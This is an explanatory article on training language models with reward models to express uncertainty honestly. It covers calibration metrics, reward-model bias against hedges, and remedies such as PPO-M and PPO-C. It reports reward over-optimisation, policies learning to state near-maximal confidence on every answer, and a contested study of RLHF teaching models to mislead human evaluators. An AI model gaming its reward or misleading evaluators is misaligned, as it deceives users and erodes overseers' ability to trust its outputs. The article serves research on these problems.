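# Training language models with reward models to be honest about their uncertainty

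## What honesty about uncertainty means, and how a reward model trains it

Large language models write fluent answers whether or not they have the facts, and a reader can rarely tell a solid answer from a guess by its tone. Developers try to train models to show which answers are guesses, usually with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scorer is often a *reward model*, a second language model trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Training with such a scorer is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the model being trained is called the *policy*. Whether the policy ends up expressing doubt, hiding it or refusing to answer depends a good deal on which of these the scorer gives high scores.

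Suppose a tester asks a policy many times what year the University of Tartu, in Estonia, first opened. The policy gives the correct year, 1632, 60% of the time. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer, such as 1802, when the university reopened after a long closure. The policy could reply in any of four ways.

| Reply | Kind of reply | What a reader takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| "1632." | Flat answer | The model knows this |
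| "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1632." | Hedge | Some doubt, of no stated size |
| "1632. I'm 60% confident." | Stated confidence | Doubt of a definite size |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | The model has no answer worth giving |

The flat answer is right more often than not, but it misleads because it conveys more certainty than the policy's record supports. It would not mislead anyone in a quiz where a blank scores nothing and everyone guesses. The hedge is honest in a limited sense, but "I'm not sure" stops being informative if the policy also writes it before an easy fact like the year of the first moon landing. A stated 60% is honest if about 60% of the answers given with that number are right, which makes it the easiest of the four to check.

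Abstention is harder to judge because it depends on how reliable an answer must be to count as knowledge. "I don't know" is a fair report if knowing means being right 95% of the time, but a poor one if the reader would have welcomed a guess that is right more than half the time. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark called Idk that sets an arbitrary threshold. It samples several answers to each question and counts the question as known if the share of right answers passes that threshold. The policy counts as knowing when Tartu opened if the threshold is 50%, so "I don't know" is an error called *over-abstention*, but the same reply is correct if the threshold is 75%.

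### Honesty and accuracy

If the policy picks 1802, the hedged reply and the 60% reply are wrong but no less honest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes an honest model, which asserts what it thinks is true even if that is false, from a truthful model, which avoids asserting falsehoods.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test on this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. Then they raise the same fact in a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and count its statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but did not lie less, so a test that only counts right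 answers would have been a poor way to rank them on honesty.

MASK would not count a confident answer to the Tartu question as a lie, though. When a model's answers to neutral prompts disagree with each other, Ren and colleagues record that it has "no belief", and by their definition a model with no belief cannot lie, however confidently it writes. Honesty about uncertainty concerns exactly these cases, so the standard has to be what the model's knowledge supports. Li and colleagues split this into self-knowledge, which is recognising what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, which is conveying it faithfully. A policy may lack self-knowledge, so that nothing inside it separates the Tartu question from an easy one, or it may fail only at self-expression, so that it has an internal signal of uncertainty but still answers "1632" without qualification.

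Experimenters cannot observe a policy's knowledge directly, so they mostly infer it from the policy's answers. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) states the assumption that makes this acceptable: when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has more likely made up an answer than learned a false belief. That seems reasonable for dates and names, but less so for popular misconceptions, which a model may have learned from thousands of repetitions in its training text.

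The aim goes back to early work on chat assistants. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, proposed that Anthropic's assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, and they included calibration in honesty. A model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. They added that a model should not merely imitate the replies of a humble-seeming expert. An expert's "I'm not sure" reflects gaps in the expert's knowledge, and the model has different gaps. Calibration is still one of Anthropic's aims. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by thezvi, lists it among the parts of honesty in *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic's models.

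### Measuring calibration

A model is *calibrated* if, for every probability p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are correct. Researchers use three numbers to measure how well calibrated a model is, or how useful its confidence is.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

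ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The *Brier score* doesn't use bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

Here are ten answers from an imaginary policy, six of them right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE | Sum of squared errors |
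|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 | 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.08 | 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 = 0.88 |
| 30% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 | 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 |
| All | 10 | 6 | 60% | **0.17** | 2.31 ÷ 10 = **0.231** |

The policy's confidence is off by 17 percentage points on average. This figure depends on how the answers are binned, a weakness that Li and colleagues point out. If all ten answers go in one bin, average confidence is 69% and accuracy is 60%, so the ECE falls from 0.17 to 0.09. It falls because the underconfident answers at 30% partly cancel the overconfident ones. Ten answers are also far too few for a reliable estimate, since one more right answer in the top group would raise its accuracy from 80% to 100%.

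The third number, *AUROC*, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers above make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 13 pairs and ties in 7, so the AUROC is (13 + 3.5) ÷ 24, or about 0.69. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

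If the policy instead writes "60%" beside all ten answers, its ECE drops to zero, because 60% of them are right. Its AUROC drops to 0.5, because every answer has the same stated confidence. Its Brier score gets slightly worse, rising from 0.231 to 0.24. A policy can therefore reach a perfect ECE by learning only its average accuracy, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that its confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

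### The training loop

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that became standard. The team, at OpenAI, built its InstructGPT models from GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations to produce the starting policy.

Next came the preference data. For each of 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine outputs, and each ranking breaks down into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer (nine outputs make 36 pairs). The reward model reads a prompt with an answer and returns one number, the score. To fit it, the team used a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a labeler prefers the first answer:

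P(first preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

The loss for a pair is −log of the probability that the formula gives to the labeler's actual choice. Suppose the reward model scores the flat "1632." at 1 and the hedged reply at 0. It then predicts that labelers will prefer the flat reply 73% of the time. If the labeler chose the flat reply, the loss is 0.31. If the labeler chose the hedged reply, the loss is 1.31, and training raises the hedged reply's score and lowers the flat reply's. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A reward score therefore has no natural zero and is not a probability that an answer is right.

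In the last step the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards what scored well. Left to itself, this process finds the reward model's mistakes. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes policies that exploit them until they produce nonsense with a high score, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. The remedy is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, known as the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The policy maximises the average of

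score − β × log(probability of the answer under the policy ÷ its probability under the starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses 2.3β points.

The penalty protects against gibberish much better than against a change of tone. If the starting policy hedges half its answers, a policy that never hedges has only doubled the probability of the unhedged versions, which adds a penalty of 0.69β per answer. If the reward model scores confident answers modestly higher, the gain in reward can outweigh that penalty.

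Three algorithms recur in this literature. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which InstructGPT used, raises the probability of answers that score above a learned estimate of the expected score, and limits the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces the learned estimate with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt. DPO (direct preference optimisation), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

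### What the score can and cannot teach

The policy learns whichever style of answer scores higher on average across right and wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives a flat answer 2 points if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and gives a hedged answer 1 and 0. At a 60% chance of being right, the flat answer averages 0.8 and the hedged one 0.6, so the policy learns to drop the hedge. If a wrong flat answer scored −2 instead, the flat answer would average 0.4, and the policy would learn to hedge.

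In principle, a reward model can teach a policy to hedge when it should, provided the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones and penalizes confident mistakes heavily enough. If it can't identify the year the University of Tartu opened, it gives 1632 and 1802 the same score, and the policy learns to use the tone that labelers liked on easy and hard questions alike.

Labelers are poorly placed to supply what is missing, because they see two texts but not the probabilities behind them. A labeler who looks up a date and finds that it is 1632 has good reason to prefer a plain "1632" to a hesitant one, even though the hesitation was warranted. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic told its crowdworkers to choose the more "helpful and honest" reply and mostly let them interpret the terms. Lambert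 points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, so both may be wrong.

The longer preprint of OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that the team measured truthfulness because they had no way to read the model's "belief" and compare it with its output. It also says that labelers put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Even so, on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. When the prompt told the models to write "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF-trained models tended more than GPT-3 to give true but uninformative replies. But Ouyang and colleagues also list "long hedging answers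 to simple questions" among the remaining faults, so RLHF does not push models in only one direction. Later work has directly tested whether reward models score hedged answers lower.

### Judges and computed rewards

A learned reward model is one of several ways to score answers. Another is a *model judge*, a general-purpose language model that grades answers according to written instructions, without being fitted to preference pairs. Developers can change what it rewards by editing those instructions, for instance to favor replies that admit doubt. Like a learned reward model, it receives only the text. Unless someone supplies the right answer, it must grade a factual claim, such as one about Estonian universities, using what it learned in training.

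A *computed reward* comes from a check against a reference answer, a program or a set of retrieved documents. Askell and colleagues anticipated it in 2021, noting that honesty is more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness and that calibration training on factual claims might need no human input. A confident tone does not affect such a check, but the check does not automatically reward honesty. Suppose the model's answer, "1632", has a 60% chance of being right. If the check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, the flat answer and the hedged one both average 0.6 and abstaining gets 0, so the policy learns to guess every time and gains nothing by saying that it is guessing. The formula has to reward honesty explicitly, either by scoring the stated confidence (for example, with the Brier score, sign reversed) or by giving "I don't know" some credit. A computed reward also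 needs questions with checkable answers, which excludes much of what people ask.

Developers can combine the two approaches. Lambert describes using a program to build preference pairs, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. A reward model trained on these pairs learns to predict correctness more than taste. It can then score answers that have no reference to check against, within the limits of what it has learned.

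## Testing whether a reward model penalises uncertainty

A developer can find out how a reward model treats doubt before training any policy on it. The method is to hold the answer fixed, change only how confident the wording is, and compare the scores:

1. Collect questions with known answers, and give each question a right answer and a wrong one.
2. Write every answer twice, once flatly and once with a hedge in front. A variant adds a high or low confidence score at the end instead.
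3. Score all the versions with the reward model.
4. Count how often the flat version scores above the hedged one, separately for right and wrong answers.

Single scores say little, because a reward score has no natural zero. Step 4 separates right answers from wrong ones because a reward model that marks down a hedge on a right answer is not necessarily at fault. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out the order they would expect from an unbiased reward model that can answer the question. For the University of Tartu it runs, from highest score to lowest:

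- "1632."
- "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1632."
- "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1802."
- "1802."

Whether a policy learns to hedge from such scores depends on the size of the gaps. Let *a* be the points that a hedge costs a right answer, and *b* the points that it gains a wrong one. A policy whose answer is right with probability p loses p × a on average by hedging and gains (1 − p) × b, so hedging pays when

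p < b ÷ (a + b)

With the invented scores used earlier (2 and −1 for flat answers, 1 and 0 for hedged ones), a and b are both 1 and the threshold is 50%. Lowering the score for the flat wrong answer to −2 raises the threshold to 67%. If b is zero or negative, hedging never increases the expected reward, however unsure the policy is, so the policy gets the most reward by sounding sure of everything. The two wrong answers are therefore the first pair to compare.

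### A hedge in front of the answer

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early version of the test, run on an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The test used 183 question-answer pairs about the capitals of countries and 30 openers that language models commonly write. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty such as "I'm 100% certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedges scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges predicts that labelers will choose the plain statement 99.7% of the time.

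By their description, though, the response was only the opener, such as "I think it's", and didn't go on to name a capital city. The scores therefore measure only a reaction to the phrase. They can't show whether the reward model would penalise a hedge less when the answer is wrong than when it is right.

Fein and colleagues filled that gap by testing the same OpenAssistant model, which uses the older DeBERTa architecture, and four newer reward models. One of these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, when they wrote their paper. They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. When only the right answer was hedged, the reward models picked it less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table gives this drop for each model. It also shows how often a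 hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer without the hedge on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong options).

| Reward model | Drop in accuracy when the right answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer scores higher, MMLU | Hedged wrong answer scores higher, PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 37.6% | 31.2% |
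| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 6.1% | 23.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 28.3% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 2.4% | 8.3% |

A figure below 50% in the last two columns means that hedging usually lowered a wrong answer's score, so b was usually negative. In Fein and colleagues' data, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the hedged wrong answer higher on most PlausibleQA questions, although they write that all five models prefer unhedged wrong answers. On multiple-choice school mathematics, all five models usually scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged right one.

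The newer models did worse than the old one on this test, partly because the old one had little accuracy to lose. On school mathematics, with answers of ordinary length, the old model picked the right answer 49.5% of the time, no better than chance.

A reward model could still be justified in penalising hedges if it did so mainly on questions where it could identify the right answer. To check this, Fein and colleagues recorded which questions each model ranked correctly when neither answer was hedged. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the right answer higher without a hedge than with one on 99.7% of the questions it had ranked correctly, and on 98.6% of those it had ranked incorrectly, where it should have favoured the hedge. AllenAI-Llama-8B came much closer to the ideal on PlausibleQA, where the figures were 84.6% and 23.5%.

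These figures come from tests of one hedging phrase, added to one-sentence answers. The phrase also makes each answer seven words longer, and Fein and colleagues found separately that several newer reward models give lower scores to wordy answers. A neutral phrase of the same length would have been a useful control, though it seems unlikely that seven extra words alone would explain a 99.7% preference.

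### A confidence score after the answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested numerical confidence scores instead of hedges. They used RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), which pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer. They added an instruction before the prompt asking for a confidence score from 0 to 10, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3. They then made four comparisons.

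| Comparison | One version | Other version | Version that should score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen |
| Confidence reversed | Chosen, low confidence | Rejected, high confidence | Chosen |
| Chosen answer twice | Chosen, high confidence | Chosen, low confidence | High confidence |
| Rejected answer twice | Rejected, high confidence | Rejected, low confidence | Low confidence |

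The reported results cover ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy trained with DPO. A DPO policy can serve as a reward model because the ratio of its probability for an answer to the starting policy's works as a score.

Without confidence scores, both models usually scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. When the rejected answer had a high confidence score and the chosen answer a low one, the rejected answer won much more often than it did without the scores. Both models also scored the same answer higher when it came with high confidence, whether labelers had chosen or rejected it. The result for rejected answers is the important one, because a good reward model would also favor high confidence in a chosen answer. Both models rewarded high confidence in rejected answers even though they could usually identify those answers as worse.

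The size of the bias depends on the setup. When Leng and colleagues removed the instruction that asked for a confidence score, the bias weakened but remained. Some rejected answers in RewardBench may also have lost because they were unclear or unhelpful rather than false, and high confidence in such an answer is less obviously a mistake.

Fein and colleagues ran a related test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because they found that some reward models favor particular numbers on a rating scale. For each question, they noted which word gave the right answer its highest score, and correlated that with whether the reward model had ranked the right answer first. The correlation would be zero if a reward model's preferred word didn't depend on whether it could answer the question. Across five models, it ranged from 0.001 for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B, so the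 better reward models favor higher stated confidence somewhat more on questions they can answer. Skywork-Llama-8B did best on this test even though it marked down hedges almost regardless of whether it could answer the question, so a developer can't assume that a reward model treats words of doubt and confidence labels the same way.

### Where the penalty comes from

Reward models learn from labelers' choices, so Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four preference datasets behind the OpenAssistant model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%). In direct comparisons, labelers chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts that expressed certainty. Labelers disfavored hedges but did not favor expressions of certainty, which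 broadly matches the order of the reward model's scores.

However, this comparison does not hold the answer fixed. Writers who hedge often know less, so labelers may have rejected some of these texts for their content rather than their tone. The labelers' preference in the data is also tiny compared with the 99.7% preference implied by the reward model's scores. One likely reason is that real pairs differ in many ways and labelers make most choices based on content, whereas the test pairs differ only in their opener.

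If the penalty is a simple reaction to hedging language, a simple edit to the reward model's activations should remove most of it. Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers, then subtracted the unhedged average from the hedged one to get a single direction. They removed each answer's component along that direction before the final layer computed the score. The drop in accuracy for hedged correct answers shrank from an average of 22.6 points to less than 2 points in every model, and in two models hedging slightly raised accuracy. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

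The edit also made the reward models' scores depend more on their knowledge. Skywork-Llama-8B now scored the flat version higher 65.4% of the time on MMLU questions it ranked correctly, compared with 33.7% on questions it got wrong. Before the edit, both figures were close to 100%. At least some of the information needed to reward hedges sensibly was already in the model, but its reaction to the phrase had outweighed that information. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the edited scores, so it is unknown whether the policy would hedge in the right places or simply hedge more.

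Adding hedges to answers can only reveal a bias against hedges, whereas *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from the reward model's choices. It samples 50 preference pairs, proposes reasons for each choice, and keeps a reason as a possible bias only if people disagreed with the choice and edits to the answers confirmed that the reason affects the score. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats confidence as one of several surface traits, along with length and flattery of the user, and edits the reward model's final layer to reduce the influence of whichever traits most affect the scores on a given dataset. Accuracy on three tests of bias rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on average across five reward models. These gains pool several traits, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting for confidence.

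### How people read a plain statement

A reward model that favors plain statements over expressions of certainty may encourage modesty, depending on how people interpret plain statements. Zhou and colleagues tested this by showing 25 people in the United States 106 questions each about obscure capitals. With each question, participants saw the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. They decided from the opening whether to rely on the reply or look the capital up later.

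Readers relied on expressions of certainty and on plain statements nearly 90% of the time each. When they saw a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. To these readers, "It's Nouakchott" sounded as sure as "I'm certain it's Nouakchott", so a policy that drops its hedges seems more confident even if it adds no expressions of certainty.

In a second experiment, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds with full answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. When the system expressed certainty only about right answers and hedged only on wrong ones, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. In another group, the system expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Those players made the correct decision 76% of the time in the rounds with misplaced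 certainty and only 86% in later rounds, although the system's wording was accurate by then. Players who instead saw the system hedge on five right answers did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%. The exact figures are uncertain because each group had 25 people and the lowest-scoring fifth were removed to screen out careless players, but the difference in recovery is large and suggests that misplaced confidence harms users more in the long run than misplaced doubt.

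In the models of the time, hedged answers were also less likely to be correct. Zhou and colleagues asked nine models from 2023 to express their certainty on four-option MMLU questions. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models were badly overconfident, but a reader would still have been right to trust the hedged answers less, and training that removes hedges takes away that information.

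### Does RLHF make the policy overconfident?

A biased reward model does not necessarily make the policy overconfident. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, and a bias towards high confidence scores has little effect if the policy never states a confidence score.

The early evidence concerned the confidence shown in a model's output probabilities rather than in its wording. Output probabilities are those a model assigns to the possible next words, and users normally don't see them. Leng and colleagues cite *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) for the finding that models are overconfident after RLHF, possibly because training sharpens these probabilities. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% and another 40%, which are odds of 3 to 2. If training cubes the odds, the first answer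 gets 77%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. Developers can undo this kind of sharpening by rescaling the probabilities, but that does not put a missing "I'm not sure" back into the text.

Zhou and colleagues compared the wording used by versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 from different stages of training. The base models and the GPT-3 version that had only been through supervised fine-tuning hedged more often than they expressed certainty. After RLHF, the models expressed certainty more often than they hedged. This is consistent with the idea that RLHF teaches models to sound certain, but the comparison doesn't measure whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

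Leng and colleagues did measure it. They compared Llama3-8B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with the same model after PPO with an ordinary reward model, and asked each model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10. The table gives their results for answers without step-by-step reasoning. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest average confidence compatible with those two numbers. It equals the average confidence if the model is overconfident in every bin.

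| Test | Accuracy, SFT → PPO | ECE, SFT → PPO | Accuracy + ECE, SFT → PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.122 → 0.110 | 0.861 → 0.884 | 0.983 → 0.994 |
| SciQ (science exams) | 0.873 → 0.911 | 0.093 → 0.068 | 0.966 → 0.979 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.718 → 0.764 | 0.208 → 0.173 | 0.926 → 0.937 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.411 → 0.465 | 0.461 → 0.425 | 0.873 → 0.890 |
| Object Counting | 0.483 → 0.491 | 0.505 → 0.508 | 0.988 → 0.999 |
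| Professional Knowledge | 0.480 → 0.505 | 0.431 → 0.408 | 0.911 → 0.912 |

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B mostly contradict their summary that PPO made calibration worse. When the model answered directly, ECE rose on two of the six tests and fell on four. When it reasoned step by step, ECE rose on only one. AUROC fell on five of the six tests with direct answers but rose on five with step-by-step reasoning.

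The last column suggests that PPO raised stated confidence on every test, by up to about two points. On SciQ and CommonsenseQA it also raised accuracy by four or five points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. The lower ECE on those tests therefore reflects better answers rather than more willingness to admit doubt. On GSM8K, accuracy fell a little and the gap grew.

Most of the overconfidence was also there before PPO, which added little by comparison. When the fine-tuned model had to answer GSM8K questions without writing out its working, it got 12% of them right but stated an average confidence of up to 98%.

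Mistral-7B, the other model in the study, fits their summary better. For direct answers, ECE rose on five of the six tests, but by less than 0.02 each time. On a test like SciQ, with 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move accuracy by a percentage point, so any one of these changes is weak evidence on its own.

A further run gives much clearer evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the policy. In the ordinary PPO run, the training prompts didn't ask for confidence scores, so the reward model had none to reward. Leng and colleagues repeated the training with the ordinary reward model, but added a request for a score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. For direct answers from Llama3-8B, ECE then rose above its level before PPO on five of the six tests. Accuracy and ECE added up to between 0.988 and 1.000, and AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.52. The policy had apparently learned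 to give almost every answer, right or wrong, a score at or near 10, as the formula for a negative b predicts.

The effect was milder for Mistral-7B, perhaps because Leng and colleagues trained it with five times the KL penalty and a fifth of the learning rate. Their two remedies, PPO-M and PPO-C, change how the stated confidence score affects the reward. With an ordinary reward model, asking for confidence scores during training can do more harm than not asking for them.

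### The claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead people

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues made the stronger claim that RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them better at their tasks, which were answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems. Nobody had set out to train the models to mislead. Such a model would argue persuasively for wrong answers, which goes further than misstating how sure it is.

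*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) re-examined the setup for the story questions and found serious faults. The policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice, but the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens (pieces of words). GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but not the story, so it could not reward correctness, only arguments that sounded good. In a rerun of the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

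They then fixed one version of the experiment, which used a general reward model trained on human preferences. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, so the reward model had access to the facts. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason step by step. With the same data, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

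Restoring the missing text had a large effect, but the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. When the re-examiners cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the result also depended on the older model or some other detail, which makes it more fragile than if missing text were the only cause.

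Wen and colleagues told the re-examiners that they had limited the information intentionally, since human evaluators often judge without seeing everything. That fairly describes much real labeling, and a reward model that can't check the facts may well reward a confident tone. But the paper didn't mention the restriction, and the policy wasn't given the story either, so it had no way to learn the right answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers normally give the policy the text it is supposed to read.

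The ICLR Blogposts re-examination reran only one version of the story task. On the programming task, it found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but it did not repeat the training. It also did not repeat the study with human evaluators, the part of the original work that bears most directly on whether people are misled.

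## Training a reward model to score stated confidence

A reward model that scores high confidence above low confidence on every answer needs training examples in which high confidence ranks below low confidence. Leng and colleagues showed this bias by adding confidence scores to finished answers, and they propose two remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model, while PPO-C keeps it unchanged and adjusts how the training program turns its score into a reward. Both use ordinary preference data and need no reference answers, so developers can apply them to open-ended questions that nobody can check. For the same reason, neither method uses direct information about whether an answer is correct.

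### PPO-M: retraining the reward model

PPO-M works in five steps:

1. Take a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer from a preference dataset.
2. Add the earlier test's request for a confidence score to the prompt.
3. Copy each answer twice. End one copy with a random high score (7 to 10) and the other with a random low score (0 to 3).
4. Fine-tune an existing reward model on the four items, so that the chosen answer scores higher with high confidence and the rejected answer scores higher with low confidence.
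5. Run PPO with the retrained reward model, and ask for confidence scores in some of the prompts.

If a labeler preferred 1632 to 1802 as the year the University of Tartu opened, the four items might be "1632. Confidence: 9", "1632. Confidence: 2", "1802. Confidence: 8" and "1802. Confidence: 1". The loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula twice:

loss = −log P(chosen, high beats chosen, low) − log P(rejected, low beats rejected, high)

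A reward model often can't determine which answer the labeler chose. If an answer has probability q of being the chosen one, given the information available to the reward model, the average loss is smallest when the answer's score with high confidence exceeds its score with low confidence by log(q ÷ (1 − q)). This gap is 1.39 points at q = 80%, zero at 50% and −1.39 at 20%. In principle, then, an answer scores higher with high confidence than with low confidence only when q is above 50%.

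This loss never compares the chosen answer with the rejected one, so the reward model's preference between them has to come from its earlier training. The loss also never compares one high score with another, so it doesn't train the reward model to distinguish 70% confidence from 100%, and it contains no scores from 4 to 6.

Leng and colleagues built the retraining data from twelve public datasets, with about 2,500 pairs from each. Where a dataset had ratings, they kept the pairs with the largest rating gaps between the two answers. In mathematics, pairs with only a weak preference often contained two routes to the same solution, so training on them would have taught the reward model to reward low confidence in a correct solution.

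They then repeated their earlier test on the Llama reward model before and after retraining. The percentages below come from their counts on roughly 3,000 RewardBench pairs.

| Comparison | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer beats rejected answer, no confidence scores | 83% | 82% |
| Chosen answer with low confidence beats rejected answer with high confidence | 48% | 69% |
| High confidence beats low confidence on a chosen answer | 97% | 64% |
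| High confidence beats low confidence on a rejected answer | 94% | 38% |

The retrained reward model kept its ability to pick the chosen answer and lost most of its blanket preference for high confidence. But it still favoured high confidence on 38% of rejected answers and low confidence on 36% of chosen ones, so a policy trained against it gets a noisy signal about when to be confident.

### PPO-C: changing the reward calculation

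PPO-C avoids the bias by hiding the confidence score from the reward model. The training program removes the score from the policy's answer, has the ordinary reward model score what is left, and then brings the stated confidence back in through a formula:

r = r0 + w × (r0 − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r0 is the score of the answer without its confidence, s is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the adjustment. After each batch, the running average moves a tenth of the way towards that batch's mean score. If the policy leaves out its confidence, the program sets s to 0.5 and the reward stays at r0.

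With w = 2, the value in the main experiments, and an average of 0.7, the formula gives these rewards.

| Score without confidence (r0) | Reward at s = 0.9 | Reward at s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

High confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. That is the right direction, but the formula is linear in s, so the expected reward is always highest at a confidence of 0 or 1. Suppose the policy has a 60% chance of getting the Tartu question right, and the reward model gives 1.2 to the right year and 0.2 to a wrong one. The expected r0 is 0.8, slightly above average. The average reward is then 0.82 for stating 60% and 0.90 for stating 100%. With enough training, the policy would state 100% on every question where its expected r0 was above average and 0% on the others. Readers could still use the stated confidence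 to sort good answers from bad ones, but they couldn't read it as the probability that an answer is right.

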